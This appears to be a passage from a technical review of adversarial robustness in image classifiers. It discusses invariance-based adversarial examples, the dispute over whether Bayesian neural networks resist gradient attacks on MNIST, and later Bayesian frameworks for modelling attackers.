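If a linear classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is, it can use only the sum of all pixel values, which is 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. In a 28-by-28-pixel image, lowering every pixel by slightly more than 1/784 makes the sum negative, so the classifier labels the white dot as black. This change has a length of about 1/28. In general, this requirement reduces the distance to the boundary from 1 to 1/√d for an image with d pixels, and trained convolutional networks closely followed this prediction.

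The invariance in this example is correct, because a white dot's class doesn't depend on its position. The altered image lies off the data, since every valid image has exactly one pixel that isn't grey. The example is therefore compatible with Gal and Smith's narrower claim, but it shows that invariance without the uncertainty they also require can bring off-manifold errors much closer to the data.

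Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Reducing a convolutional network's shift invariance made it more robust on both datasets.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also have too much invariance. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input changed in a way that alters its true class but not the model's prediction. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Small changes rarely affect it, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* points out that a 1 and an image that people read as a 4 can become identical after this step.

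Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much of an image trained networks ignore. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier doesn't use the rest. They combined the scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and turned the combined list back into an image. The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based search produced images like this for an ordinary ResNet.

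Training for robustness can make this problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered images so that people saw a different digit. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand.

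The guarantee gives most test images a region in which the label never changes, much like the balls in the proof of Gal and Smith's lemma, but these regions also contained other digits. An idealised network with full coverage would avoid this, because the other digits would be in its enlarged training set with their own labels. Without full coverage, a valid image can lie inside a ball of the wrong class, and the network then confidently mislabels it without changing its prediction.

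### The dispute over Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues offered a theoretical reason to expect Bayesian networks to be robust. In the limit of unlimited data and very large networks, every trained network has zero loss over the whole data manifold. The loss is therefore flat along the manifold, and its gradient can only point off the manifold. For each network with such a gradient, another network agrees with it on the data but has the opposite gradient. If the prior over weights is uninformative, both networks count equally and their gradients cancel in the average, so a gradient-based attack on the average has no direction to follow.

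The same cancellation would help with Gal and Smith's second condition. Suppose two networks each give the right class a score of 5 on the data. A score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so both are 99.3% sure of the right class. After a step off the manifold, one network's score rises to 15 and the other's falls to −5. Their average probability is then about 50%, so the averaged prediction is undecided instead of confidently wrong.

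In Carbone and colleagues' experiments, HMC networks kept 96% to 97% accuracy on MNIST under gradient attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1. Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy further, to 85%. They took this to confirm that the gradients had vanished, but it could equally mean that the attacks were not working. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) made similar claims.

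Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found three faults. The attacks averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of computing the gradient of the averaged prediction. Very large scores made many gradients round to zero. The code also converted scores to probabilities twice, which weakened the attack. After they corrected these faults, HMC's accuracy under attack fell to 2.2%. They used a limit of 0.3 rather than 0.1, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

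They also trained their own networks. The table gives results for MNIST with changes of up to 0.3. To test detection, they mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and rejected the most uncertain ones first. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

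| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Detection, attack on the label only | Detection, attack on label and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | not reported | not reported |
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 63% | 60% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 25% | 27% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 39% | 18% |

None of the Bayesian networks classified attacked images better than the ordinary network, and smaller limits made no significant difference. Dropout was usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, even when the attack ignored uncertainty. HMC did better than random rejection on MNIST but not on Fashion-MNIST, where it scored 48% and 41%. This partly supports Gal and Smith's view that better inference leaves fewer holes, though some remained with HMC.

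Feng and colleagues also re-examined a 2018 paper in which Smith and Gal reported using dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial images of cats and dogs. They found errors in its code too, and once they fixed them, detection was no better than chance. The ensemble experiment with cats and dogs followed that paper's set-up, so its AUC of 0.77 is uncertain, but it is not refuted because Feng and colleagues did not re-test that experiment.

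None of this contradicts either theorem. Feng and colleagues say they don't dispute Carbone and colleagues' theory, and no network they attacked satisfies Gal and Smith's definition. The HMC networks in these experiments had only about 100,000 parameters, so larger ones could behave differently. But the experiments remove most of the evidence that near-exact inference brings a real network close to the ideal.

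Later work no longer relies on Bayesian averaging for protection. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents attacks that alter a model's whole predictive distribution, including its uncertainty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) adds the attacker to the model through a distribution p(x′ | x, ω), which describes how an attacker might turn a clean input x into the observed input x′. The defence either infers the likely clean inputs from x′ or trains the network on inputs drawn from that distribution.
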